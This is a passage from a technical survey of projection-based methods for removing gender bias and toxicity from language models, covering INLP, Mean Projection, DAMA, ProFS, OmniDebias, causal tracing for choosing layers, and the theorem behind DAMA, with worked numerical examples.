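A second way to define the bias direction doesn't need hand-picked pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a model's vectors, and treats the classifier's weight vector $w$ as the direction to delete. After the projection, $w^\top x$ is zero for every projected vector $x$, so that classifier can no longer predict gender. A new classifier trained on the projected vectors can often still predict gender from other directions, so the method repeats these steps until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common class. This end state is called linear guardedness, and the method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the combined edit is a single orthogonal projection.

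Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on a table of word embeddings. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he", the 7,500 furthest towards "she" and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. They also compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten hand-picked differences, such as "she" minus "he". A classifier scored 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after the hand-picked deletions, which means much of the gender information lay outside the hand-picked differences.

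INLP guarantees nothing about nonlinear predictors. A small neural network still recovered gender from the edited word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Stereotyped professions also tended to stay close to other words that originally had the same gender bias.

The labels limit what INLP can separate. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position between "he" and "she", which reflects both factual and stereotypical gender. For a separate experiment on biographies, they trained each classifier on people in one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be predictable among nurses even when it is unpredictable across the whole dataset. Since these people all have the same job, the classifier has to rely on other differences between the men and women, including the pronouns in their biographies. This approach suits a system that should ignore an applicant's gender, but it would not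 suit an edit meant to keep stated gender and remove the stereotype.

A classifier's weights can also point away from the gender difference itself. Suppose two numbers describe each word. The first is higher by 1 on average for male words, while the second has the same average for both groups. Within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second number reveals nothing about gender alone, but a classifier can use it to cancel some of the fluctuation in the first. For normally distributed groups that share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and whose averages differ by $\delta$, the best linear weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$:

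$$\delta = (1,\ 0), \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \ \propto\ (1,\ -0.8).$$

Deleting the direction $(1, -0.8)$ leaves a difference of about $(0.39, 0.49)$ between the two averages, which is 62% as long as the original difference. A second round of INLP would remove this too, but it would also erase all the information in the two numbers. Deleting $\delta$ instead makes the averages equal in one step and keeps the second number.

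*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this alternative under the name Mean Projection, which removes the direction between the two groups' averages. One such projection protected word embeddings against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on a test of associations between groups of words, but most of INLP's effects came after it had reached linear guardedness. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler forms of gender bias.

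Later rounds of INLP can also remove information about other attributes. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to representations of face photographs from CLIP, a 2021 model that links images and text. A linear classifier predicted gender with 95% accuracy before the edit, 93% after removing one gender direction, 68% after five and 59% after ten. Removing ten *age* directions instead lowered gender accuracy to 55%, so the directions that classifiers had learned for age also carried a great deal of gender information, but removing ten gender directions barely affected predictions of age or race.

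### The push towards a pronoun

A classifier can find gender information that the model never uses when it chooses a word. DAMA's definition starts from the model's own predictions. For each feed-forward layer they edit, Limisiewicz and colleagues go through the following steps:

1. They run the model on prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and record the key that reaches the output matrix at the last token. Side by side, these keys form a matrix $U$.
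2. For each prompt, they search for three values, one that makes "he" the likely next word, one for "she" and one for "they".
3. They average the three values for each prompt and subtract that average from each of them.
4. They compute $\hat{U} = WU$, the vectors that the layer actually writes after these prompts.
5. They use partial least squares to find the directions that best link $\hat{U}$ to the values from step 3, and keep the first $d_c$ of them as the columns of $B$.
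6. They build the projector $P$ that deletes the subspace spanned by these columns, replace $W$ with $PW$ and move on to the next layer.

Step 2 requires a small optimisation. Let $P_z$ be the model's predictions when the vector $z$ replaces the layer's output at the last token. For a prompt $X$ and a pronoun $o$, the value is

$$z_o = \arg\min_z \Big[ -\log P_z(o \mid X) + \lambda_1 D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid X') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid X')\big) + \lambda_2 \|z\|^2 \Big].$$

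The first term rewards a high probability for the pronoun. The second penalises changes to the model's predictions on general prompts $X'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The third keeps the vector short. The search takes 20 gradient steps with $\lambda_1 = 0.0625$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.2$. It adjusts only $z$, so the model's weights stay fixed until the projection.

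The subtraction in step 3 removes whatever the three values have in common, such as a push towards pronouns in general. For example, if one entry is 5 for "he", 2 for "they" and −1 for "she", the average is 2 and the centred entries are 3, 0 and −3.

Partial least squares (PLS) finds links between two sets of paired vectors, whereas PCA finds where a single set varies most, whatever the cause. PLS chooses one direction in each set so that the projections of paired vectors onto these directions have the greatest possible covariance. It then subtracts what those directions explain and finds the next pair. Ravfogel and colleagues note that PLS resembles INLP, which also finds directions one after another but trains a classifier to find each.

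The published equations have a gap at this point. They pair each column of $\hat{U}$ with all three values for its prompt. A linear fit cannot give three answers for one input, so the best it can do is predict their average, and step 3 has made that average zero. In symbols, if $\hat{u}_i$ is what the layer writes after prompt $i$ and $\tilde{z}$ are the centred values, the covariance that PLS tries to maximise comes from the matrix

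$$\sum_i \hat{u}_i\,(\tilde{z}_{i,\text{he}} + \tilde{z}_{i,\text{they}} + \tilde{z}_{i,\text{she}})^\top = 0.$$

If the equations are taken literally, PLS can find only rounding error. The working code presumably differs from them in some detail, such as how it pairs or centres the values. The method still clearly aims to find the directions in which the layer's usual output after a stereotyped prompt varies with a push towards one pronoun.

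This definition is useful because it is tied to the model's behaviour: the values come from vectors that change which pronoun the model predicts. It is also broad for that reason. "They" is plural as well as gender-neutral, so part of the contrast among the three values concerns number instead of gender. A more serious problem is that the model may use the same direction to predict "he" after "king" as after "lifeguard". Limisiewicz and colleagues tried to protect factual gender by excluding every profession with a factual score beyond ±0.25 from the training prompts. This keeps those words out of the estimate, but it doesn't prevent the model from using one direction for both factual and stereotypical gender. In LLaMA 7B, the edit weakened both signals. The successor method, 2DAMA, exempts dimensions that carry factual gender.

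### Separating the target from shared content

Paired inputs often differ in more than the attribute of interest. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) addresses this problem with ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). ProFS targets toxic language, but like DAMA, it edits the model by projecting feed-forward output matrices.

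ProFS starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. In each layer it takes one vector for each text, $x_i^+$ for the toxic member of pair $i$ and $x_i^-$ for the other. The method assumes that these vectors are sums of a few parts:

$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + Cg_i + \text{noise}, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + Cg_i + \text{noise}.$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average of the non-toxic texts. The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, the columns of $C$ are directions for the subject matter, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ state how much of each a text contains. This is a factor model, which explains many observed numbers by a few hidden ones. Subtracting the two vectors cancels the subject matter and leaves

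$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = (a_i^+ - a_i^-)\mu + Bf_i + \text{noise}.$$

ProFS then removes the component along $\mu$ from every difference and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $T$. A singular value decomposition of $T$ gives a list of directions, ordered by how far the rows extend along them overall, from most to least. This is PCA without subtracting the average. If there were no noise, the first $k$ directions would span exactly the toxic subspace, apart from any part of it along $\mu$. Noise adds an error at most proportional to the size of the noise divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction, so more pairs give a better estimate.

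Uppaal and colleagues checked the model on GPT-2 medium (2019, 355 million parameters) by listing the words closest to each direction. The average $\mu$ was closest to punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the". The first two singular directions were closest to swear words and insults, the third to "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to "nation" and "globalization". Subject matter had therefore not fully cancelled. A program wrote the toxic texts as new continuations of each opening, so a pair could differ in topic too. Removing four directions instead of two would have deleted some of that content.

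Deleting $\mu$ from the differences turned out to be essential. On GPT-2, with 500 pairs, the results were as follows:

| Version | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-2 | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| ProFS with $\mu$ removed from the differences | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| ProFS without this step | 9.9 | 94.9 |

Without the step, $\mu$ becomes the first singular direction, so the edit removes a direction the model uses for its most common words. The last row has the best toxicity score only because the model no longer writes sensible text. One continuation of "The quick brown fox" began with "urchin (Phacronictes alb". The step probably matters less for gender than for loosely matched pairs, because two sentences that differ only in a pronoun should have nearly the same component along $\mu$.

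Flipped labels do not affect the estimate. If someone mislabels a pair, its row $t_i$ in $T$ becomes $-t_i$. The singular directions depend only on

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top,$$

and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$. In the experiments, ProFS performed almost the same when half of the labels were wrong. Strictly, flipping labels also changes which texts go into $\mu$, but the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction in GPT-2. The PCA of Bolukbasi and colleagues is unaffected for the same reason, since the order of the words in a pair does not matter. Mean Projection lacks this protection. With half of the labels wrong at random, the two groups would have roughly the same average, and there would be no difference left to delete.

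Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred text in each pair. DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 36.4% with 2,000 pairs, while ProFS lowered it to 26.8% with 500 and still reduced it substantially with as few as 50. DPO raised perplexity slightly less, to 29.9, but mislabelled pairs worsened its results. On four larger models from 2021 to 2023, with six to seven billion parameters, ProFS changed average scores on seven general tests by less than one percentage point. In a broader test on one of them, Mistral 7B, an AI judge preferred the ProFS-edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time, and the DPO-trained model's answers to the original's 74.1% of the time.

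### Keeping the average difference

The methods above that use male–female differences remove what those differences share. Lin and colleagues' OmniDebias keeps the shared part and removes the rest. They argue that changing "male" to "female" should have the same effect on a model's vectors whatever the person's job, and they attribute any difference in that effect, such as between CEOs and nurses, to stereotypes.

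For an occupation $c$, let $h(\text{male}, c)$ be the model's vector for a phrase such as "male CEO". OmniDebias computes the male–female difference and then its deviation from the average over all occupations:

$$\Delta(c) = h(\text{male}, c) - h(\text{female}, c), \qquad r(c) = \Delta(c) - \operatorname{mean}_{c'} \Delta(c').$$

Next, the method removes the five directions that best distinguish the occupations from the deviations, to avoid treating the content of a job as bias. A singular value decomposition of what remains gives three bias directions. The full method repeats this for race and age, and for images as well as text, then merges the results into three or four directions per layer.

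In the models Lin and colleagues examined, the angle between the difference for a particular context and the mean difference averaged about 30°. For gender, the differences for stereotypically male and female jobs tended to deviate from the mean in opposite directions.

A small example shows that this nearly reverses the first definition. Suppose a model's vectors have three entries, which encode, in order, gender, occupation, and whether the person fits the job's stereotype. The male–female difference is $(2, 0, 1)$ for CEOs and $(2, 0, -1)$ for nurses. Each is about 27° from their average, $(2, 0, 0)$. The pair-difference method takes $(1, 0, 0)$ as its first component and deletes it. OmniDebias subtracts the average, finds deviations of $(0, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0, -1)$, and deletes $(0, 0, 1)$.

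| Phrase | Original | Pair differences, one component | OmniDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| male CEO | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0) |
| female CEO | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, −0.5) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| male nurse | (1, −1, −0.5) | (0, −1, −0.5) | (1, −1, 0) |
| female nurse | (−1, −1, 0.5) | (0, −1, 0.5) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| nurse | (−0.5, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (−0.5, −1, 0) |

After the first edit, the entry for gender no longer shows that the CEO or the nurse is a woman, although this is in the text. The model still represents the female CEO as unusual and the female nurse as typical. OmniDebias keeps both women's gender and removes the distinction between unusual and typical. Such a distinction can appear in a real model's writing. Before the edit, one of the models described female CEOs, but not male CEOs, as balancing motherhood with work.

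In the last row, the word "nurse" alone leans towards "female", as it does in LLaMA's pronoun predictions. Deleting the pair difference removes this lean, but OmniDebias leaves it unchanged because it lies along the direction that the method keeps. Even if the word also pulled "male nurse" and "female nurse" equally towards "female", the subtraction would cancel that pull. On this reasoning, OmniDebias should do little to reduce bias on prompts such as "The nurse laughed because", the kind for which Limisiewicz and colleagues designed DAMA. However, real models are more complicated than this example, and OmniDebias did make images more balanced for prompts that stated no gender.

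The deviations may also include harmless differences between jobs. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because people tend to leave out what others will assume. A model could therefore represent "male nurse" differently partly because the phrase is common, and OmniDebias would count this as bias.

The two definitions can overlap. If the pair-difference method used two components in this example, it would also delete $(0, 0, 1)$. Standard PCA, which subtracts the average difference first, would find the same direction as OmniDebias.

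### One direction or many

The methods differ widely in how many directions they delete. Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted one. ProFS removes two from each edited layer of GPT-2 and ten from the larger models, and OmniDebias removes three or four. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and ran 300 rounds of INLP on BERT's representations of biographies. This roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession, but the classifier's overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

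DAMA removes the most, and the share grows with the size of the model:

| Model | Width of the residual stream | Directions removed per edited layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 256 | 6% |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 512 | 10% |
| LLaMA 30B | 6,656 | 1,024 | 15% |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 2,048 | 25% |

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose these numbers by trial rather than by measuring how many dimensions gender occupies. For the 7B model, they tried values from 32 to 1,024, doubling each time, and found that removing more directions reduced bias further but raised perplexity. For the larger models, they ran a coarser search over the number of directions and layers. A different balance between bias and perplexity would have given different numbers.

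Deleting a subspace this large removes much of any vector. Deleting 2,048 random perpendicular directions in an 8,192-dimensional space would remove a quarter of a vector's squared length on average. A useful control would therefore be to delete a random subspace of the same size, which would show how much of DAMA's effect depends on finding the right directions.

INLP's long runs are weaker evidence for many bias directions than they seem. In the example with two correlated numbers, INLP needed two rounds although the groups' averages differed along only one direction, and Mean Projection matched 35 rounds of INLP by deleting a single direction. For an attribute with two values, deleting one well-chosen direction can be enough to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the attribute, a result that LEACE builds on. But this result applies only to one set of vectors at one point in the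 model. Later nonlinear layers may still recover gender, and a direction estimated from one set of prompts may miss some of the ways a stereotype affects the next word.

Other methods choose the number of directions from the data. Uppaal and colleagues first used a statistical procedure to estimate how many singular directions stand out from the noise. For GPT-2, the estimate was most often two or three per layer, and they chose the final number from this narrower range by cross-validation. Lin and colleagues varied their settings one at a time and found that three bias directions generally worked best. Using fewer missed some of the bias, while adding more began to include unrelated content in the edit.

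## Choosing which matrices to edit

LLaMA 7B has 32 feed-forward output matrices, and DAMA projects nine of them. Deleting a direction from a layer that writes nothing along it has no effect, so choosing which matrices to edit requires knowing which layers write the stereotypical signal. Limisiewicz and colleagues looked for these layers with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts.

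### Causal tracing

The method compares three kinds of run on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The lifeguard laughed because" as usual, and the researchers record every layer's output at every token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the profession's tokens, so that the model can no longer tell which profession the prompt names.
3. In each restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one recorded output, from a single feed-forward layer at a single token position.

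The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the professions' token vectors. Less noise left some of the stereotype in place, and more could also hide that the subject is a person.

For every layer and position, the researchers then measure the lead of "he" over "she" and fit the same regression as before on the stereotypical and factual scores. Suppose the corrupted run gives "he" a lead of 0.07 after both "lifeguard" and "nurse", because neither word is recognisable. If restoring layer 20's output at "because" changes the lead to 0.12 for the lifeguard and −0.05 for the nurse, the difference between the two leads must come from that output. A positive $a_s$ therefore means that restoring the layer's output is enough to bring back part of the stereotype, and a positive $a_f$ means the same for factual gender.

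In LLaMA 7B, the regression fitted best in layers 0–5 at the profession's tokens and in layers 18–25 at the last token of the prompt. This pattern is consistent with how the model works, since attention must carry the information from "lifeguard" to "because". In the final layers, the slopes were weakly negative, so restoring those outputs pushed the pronoun slightly away from the stereotype.

Restoring attention outputs instead produced effects spread over more layers and positions. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that attention mostly reflects bias from the feed-forward layers. This is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if many attention layers each contributed a little.

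### The layers DAMA edits

Limisiewicz and colleagues chose the later of the two sites for two reasons. Its layers seemed to carry less factual gender, and they expected an edit there to generalise better to professions outside the training prompts. The larger models showed similar patterns at similar relative depths, and the edits cover roughly the 65th to the 93rd percentile of the stack:

| Model | Layers in the model | Layers edited | Number edited |
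|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 32 | 21–29 | 9 |
| LLaMA 13B | 40 | 26–36 | 11 |
| LLaMA 30B | 60 | 39–55 | 17 |
| LLaMA 65B | 80 | 52–71 | 20 |

For the 7B model, the edited range only partly matches the traced one. Layers 18–20 showed strong effects in the tracing but were not edited, while layers 26–29 were edited even though they lie beyond the traced peak. The researchers also based their final choice on a search that started at a fixed layer and added the layers above it. Editing more layers reduced bias but raised perplexity, until the edit included the model's last two layers, when both bias and perplexity got worse.

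The negative slopes explain the effect on bias. If earlier layers write 3 units towards "he" and a final layer writes 1 unit away from it, the stream ends at 2. Projecting that layer's matrix removes the correction and leaves the stream at 3.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) suggests why perplexity might worsen too. In experiments on factual recall, late feed-forward layers lowered the probability of whichever token was most likely at that point. If LLaMA's last layers do the same, they would lower the probability of "he" after "lifeguard" and "she" after "nurse", as they would for any leading token. Damaging this general function would harm predictions on ordinary text.

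The search on the 7B model always began at the same layer, so it cannot show that layers 21–29 are a better choice than, say, layers 10–18.

### Editing in sequence

DAMA edits layers from lowest to highest, finishing each edit before estimating the next layer's subspace. Projecting layer 21 changes the residual stream, so layer 22's inputs and outputs change too. A subspace estimated from the original model would describe outputs that no longer occur. If layer 22 compensates for some of the removed signal, an estimate from the edited model can capture that too.

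The order matters because a layer's inputs depend only on the layers below it. Editing layer 21 after layer 25 would make the estimate for layer 25 out of date. Working upwards avoids this problem for the keys but not entirely for the target values. The search for the layer 21 output that makes "he" likely runs the whole model, including layers 22–29, which DAMA has not yet edited.

### Is the traced layer the best one to edit?

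In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that tracing shows where to edit, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They traced each fact and then rewrote it at several layers with ROME, Meng and colleagues' method, which changes one feed-forward output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Edits generally worked no better at layers where the fact had a strong tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

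The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others.

Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, which is closer to what DAMA does. Across all their editing tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers have written.

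Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is stored. They tried to make Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA, more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention based on average activations, editing heads chosen by a classifier worked much better than editing random ones. When they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning the full model. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads worked even when edited alone, and none of the five had scored well on the classifier. By the same reasoning, DAMA's success at layers 21–29 is weak evidence that the stereotypes are stored there.

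However, location should matter more for a projection than for these edits, because a projection can only delete what a layer already writes. ROME and the trained edits can make a layer write something new, which can override the rest of the model from almost anywhere. DAMA also makes one edit for all professions, so the choice of layers depends on which ones matter on average, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could pick the best layer for each fact. They add that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently from short factual statements.

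Tracing shows that a layer's output is *sufficient* to restore some of the stereotype when the information is otherwise missing. But a deletion succeeds only if the output is *necessary*, meaning that the rest of the model cannot produce the same effect without it. If two layers write the same signal, tracing could show a strong effect for both, yet deleting the signal from only one might change little.

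Later studies give localisation a limited role:

- *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared several ways of choosing which weights to edit. When the task was to change facts about athletes, a manual choice of components preserved general ability better than causal tracing did. For another set of facts, the choice made little difference to general ability.
- Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not coincide with them. They therefore chose layers by measuring how well edits worked.
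- *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removed knowledge of particular people from models that handle text and images. It combined tracing with other tests, such as transplanting weights, and found that the layers this identified were important for removing only the intended knowledge.

Tracing is therefore best used to draw up a shortlist, followed by trial edits at the traced layers and elsewhere.

### Compensation by later layers

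Deleting a signal from one layer can change what later layers output. *The Hydra Effect* found that disabling one attention layer led another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined neurons in the final feed-forward layer that offset the loss of an attention head, and its tests included Llama 7B.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these later components do not switch on in response to damage. In their account, the components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and the opposition weakens when the signal does. They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and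 false) to −1 (reversed), and measured each later component's contribution to the verdict:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight. For example, if "own" is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 when the signal is at normal strength and +0.2 when it is removed. Because of this 0.5 increase, removing a signal worth 2 units would weaken the verdict by only 1.5. Of 81 later components, 68 had a $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This share may not be typical, because the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

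The last layers of LLaMA 7B appear to counteract the gender stereotype. If they do, they should counteract it less after DAMA edits the layers below them, so the model's overall bias should fall by less than the edit removes from those layers.

A projection removes what two groups share along $v$ as well as the difference between them. Suppose a layer writes 5 units along $v$ after stereotypically male jobs and 3 after stereotypically female ones. Setting both to 4 would remove the difference, but a projection sets both to 0. Later layers then receive an input outside their usual range, where the straight-line relationship may no longer hold.

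Compensation can also begin in the next layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The reversal grows with the strength of the previous layer's output. It also varies by direction, with the next layer cancelling some directions completely and reinforcing others. Deleting a bias direction from a single layer might therefore have almost no effect, or a larger one than expected. The reversal is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which is a reason to edit later layers, as DAMA does.

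*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) erased an interference term that arises when two models' weights are merged, then measured how much of it came back. After erasure at layer 3 or 8, the network rebuilt the term almost exactly by the final layer. The term returned to 94% of its original size after erasure at layer 14, and to 84% after erasure at layer 20. The paper concludes that erasure should happen late, when few layers remain to rebuild the term.

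That experiment erased the term at one point, while DAMA edits nine consecutive layers, so the signal has fewer places to re-enter. In LLaMA 7B, the signal can still return through the unedited attention layers and the last two feed-forward layers. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not report how much of it returns.

### Attention heads as an alternative

Attention layers can also be edited. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) uses a method called ROBIN to project a bias subspace out of individual heads. ROBIN ranks heads by how much small changes in their attention weights affect the model's loss on sentences with "he" or "she". For each of the top 20 heads, it then compares the head's outputs for sentences that differ only in their pronouns, finds the four directions in which the outputs differ most, and removes those directions.

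Jahan compared this with switching off whole attention heads. Here, the "gap" is the average difference in probability, in percentage points, between a WinoBias sentence's original pronouns and the swapped ones, not the accuracy difference $\Delta S$. The perplexity figures for the two BERT models use a variant of perplexity suited to filling in masked words.

| Model | Gap: original | Gap: heads off | Gap: projection | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: heads off | Perplexity: projection |
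|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 | 20.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 13.6 | 25.2 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 | 10.5 | 9.8 | 71.4 | 96.3 | 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 126.2 | 311.9 | 135.3 |

Switching heads off reduced the gap more than projection did in two of the four models, but projection raised perplexity far less in all four. The two methods ranked heads slightly differently, but their top 20 shared at least 15 heads, so most of the difference in results probably comes from how the heads were edited. A head that carries gender information also has other functions, and projection preserves most of them.

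The evidence for reduced bias is weaker. Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result. StereoSet scores did not change consistently. The gap, like the pronoun difference $y$, can also shrink simply because both pronouns become less likely. All four models are small and date from 2018 or 2019.

ROBIN applies its projection while the model runs, which adds 7–11% to the running time. An editor could avoid this slowdown by multiplying the weights on the right, as described earlier. If $W_h$ is the head's group of columns in the attention output matrix and the rows of $V_h$ are the four directions, replacing $W_h$ with $W_h(I - V_h^\top V_h)$ gives the same result.

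Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) compared their selected heads with random ones in *BiasGym*, a comparison Jahan did not make. They studied stereotypes about nationalities in five models with three to nine billion parameters. To find the relevant heads, they trained a new token to stand for a country with a given stereotype, such as that its people are always late, and measured which heads favoured the stereotyped answer. An AI judge then rated the stereotypes in the models' writing from 0 to 3.

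In one comparison, switching off 12 of the selected heads lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 1.34 to 0.91, while switching off 12 random heads lowered it to 1.19. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 1.49 to 1.14 with selected heads and to 1.22 with random ones. The choice of heads mattered less in the larger model, where random heads achieved about three quarters of the improvement. A similar control with randomly chosen layers would show how much DAMA gains from tracing.

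### Differences between models and training stages

The right component to edit may depend on the model family. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, traced stereotypes in four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the word for a social group in StereoSet sentences, such as "girls", and measured how much of the lost preference for the stereotype came back when they restored the outputs of the first few layers at that word. The results for gender, before any instruction training, were as follows:

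| Model | Feed-forward outputs restored | Attention outputs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 1% |
| Pythia 1B | 68% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14% | 8% |

The Llama result supports DAMA's focus on feed-forward layers, although it concerns the early site, while DAMA edits the later one. In Qwen2.5, either the feed-forward or the attention component is enough to restore most of the preference, so attention could still carry it equally well after projecting only the feed-forward matrices. The noise also removed less than half of each model's original preference for the gender stereotype, and the tracing results cover only the part it removed.

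Yahia and colleagues found that bias scores in OLMo 2 1B rose most sharply within the first 7% of pre-training, when a model learns from a very large body of text, and remained fairly stable afterwards. Later training to follow instructions barely changed where the signal was located. Vectors recorded in a base model also restored the preference in its instruction-trained version about as well as that version's own vectors did. An editor who has traced a base model can therefore expect much the same layers to matter in the instruction-trained version.

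The paper concludes that effective debiasing requires changes during pre-training rather than relying on later alignment training. Its experiments did not include weight edits, so they leave open whether a projection could remove a stereotype that further training does not.

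## What the optimality theorems prove and assume

Many matrices could replace a layer's output matrix and write nothing to the bias subspace. The zero matrix is one, but it would also delete everything else the layer does. Limisiewicz and colleagues support DAMA with a theorem about which of these replacements has the smallest error. LEACE, also from 2023, has a weaker requirement that permits smaller edits, and a 2025 theorem combines the two.

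### DAMA's theorem

Let the columns of $U$ be $n$ keys, $u_1$ to $u_n$, and let the columns of $V$ be the values that the layer should write for them. Let $C$ be the subspace to remove and $P_C$ the orthogonal projection onto it, so that $P = I - P_C$ is the projector that deletes it. The theorem concerns the problem

$$\min_W \|WU - V\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wu_j \perp C \ \text{ for every } j,$$

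where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = (I - P_C)\,VU^\top(UU^\top)^{-1}.$$

Without the constraint, ordinary least squares gives $W_0 = VU^\top(UU^\top)^{-1}$. The best constrained matrix is therefore the best unconstrained one with $C$ projected out.

The proof splits each value $v_j$ into a part inside $C$ and a part outside it. If $W$ obeys the constraint, then $Wu_j - (I - P_C)v_j$ is perpendicular to $C$, while $P_Cv_j$ lies in $C$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

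$$\|Wu_j - v_j\|^2 = \|Wu_j - (I - P_C)v_j\|^2 + \|P_Cv_j\|^2.$$

The last term does not depend on $W$, so minimizing the sum over the keys is an ordinary least-squares problem with target $(I - P_C)V$, and $\hat{W}$ is its solution. Since $P_C(I - P_C) = 0$, $\hat{W}$ also satisfies the constraint, so no other matrix that satisfies it has a smaller error.

The toy layer from earlier maps the keys $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ to $(2, 2, 3)$ and $(2, -2, -1)$. If these are the target values, the original matrix fits them exactly. The projected matrix has a squared error of 8 because it deletes the part $(2, 2, 0)$ from the first value. By the theorem, no matrix whose outputs for these keys are perpendicular to $(1, 1, 0)$ has a smaller error. In general, the constraint adds an error equal to the total squared length of the components in $C$ of $W_0$'s outputs for the given keys.

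The theorem takes $C$ as given and holds for any subspace, including one unrelated to gender, so it does not show whether DAMA has found the right directions.

### Is a trained matrix a least-squares map?

DAMA multiplies the layer's trained matrix $W$ by $P$, whereas the theorem multiplies $W_0$ by $P$. Limisiewicz and colleagues assume that the two matrices are equal because gradient-based training produced $W$. Whether they are equal depends on what $V$ contains.

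If $V$ contains the layer's own outputs, so that $V = WU$, the assumption holds because $WUU^\top(UU^\top)^{-1} = W$. The theorem then proves only that, of all the matrices that write nothing to $C$ for the given keys, $PW$ produces the outputs closest to the original ones.

Limisiewicz and colleagues instead describe $V$ as the values that lead to gendered pronouns. They search for these vectors after training, so training never fitted the matrix to them. DAMA centres the values so that they add up to zero for each prompt. This makes $VU^\top$ zero and $W_0$ the zero matrix, so the assumption clearly fails.

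A weaker version of the assumption is easier to defend. Training reduces the model's error in predicting the next token. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of that error with respect to the layer's output for key $u_j$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\sum_j g_ju_j^\top$, which is zero at an exact minimum. If we define a target $v_j = Wu_j - g_j$, which is the current output moved one step in the direction that reduces the error, then

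$$\sum_j (Wu_j - v_j)\,u_j^\top = 0.$$

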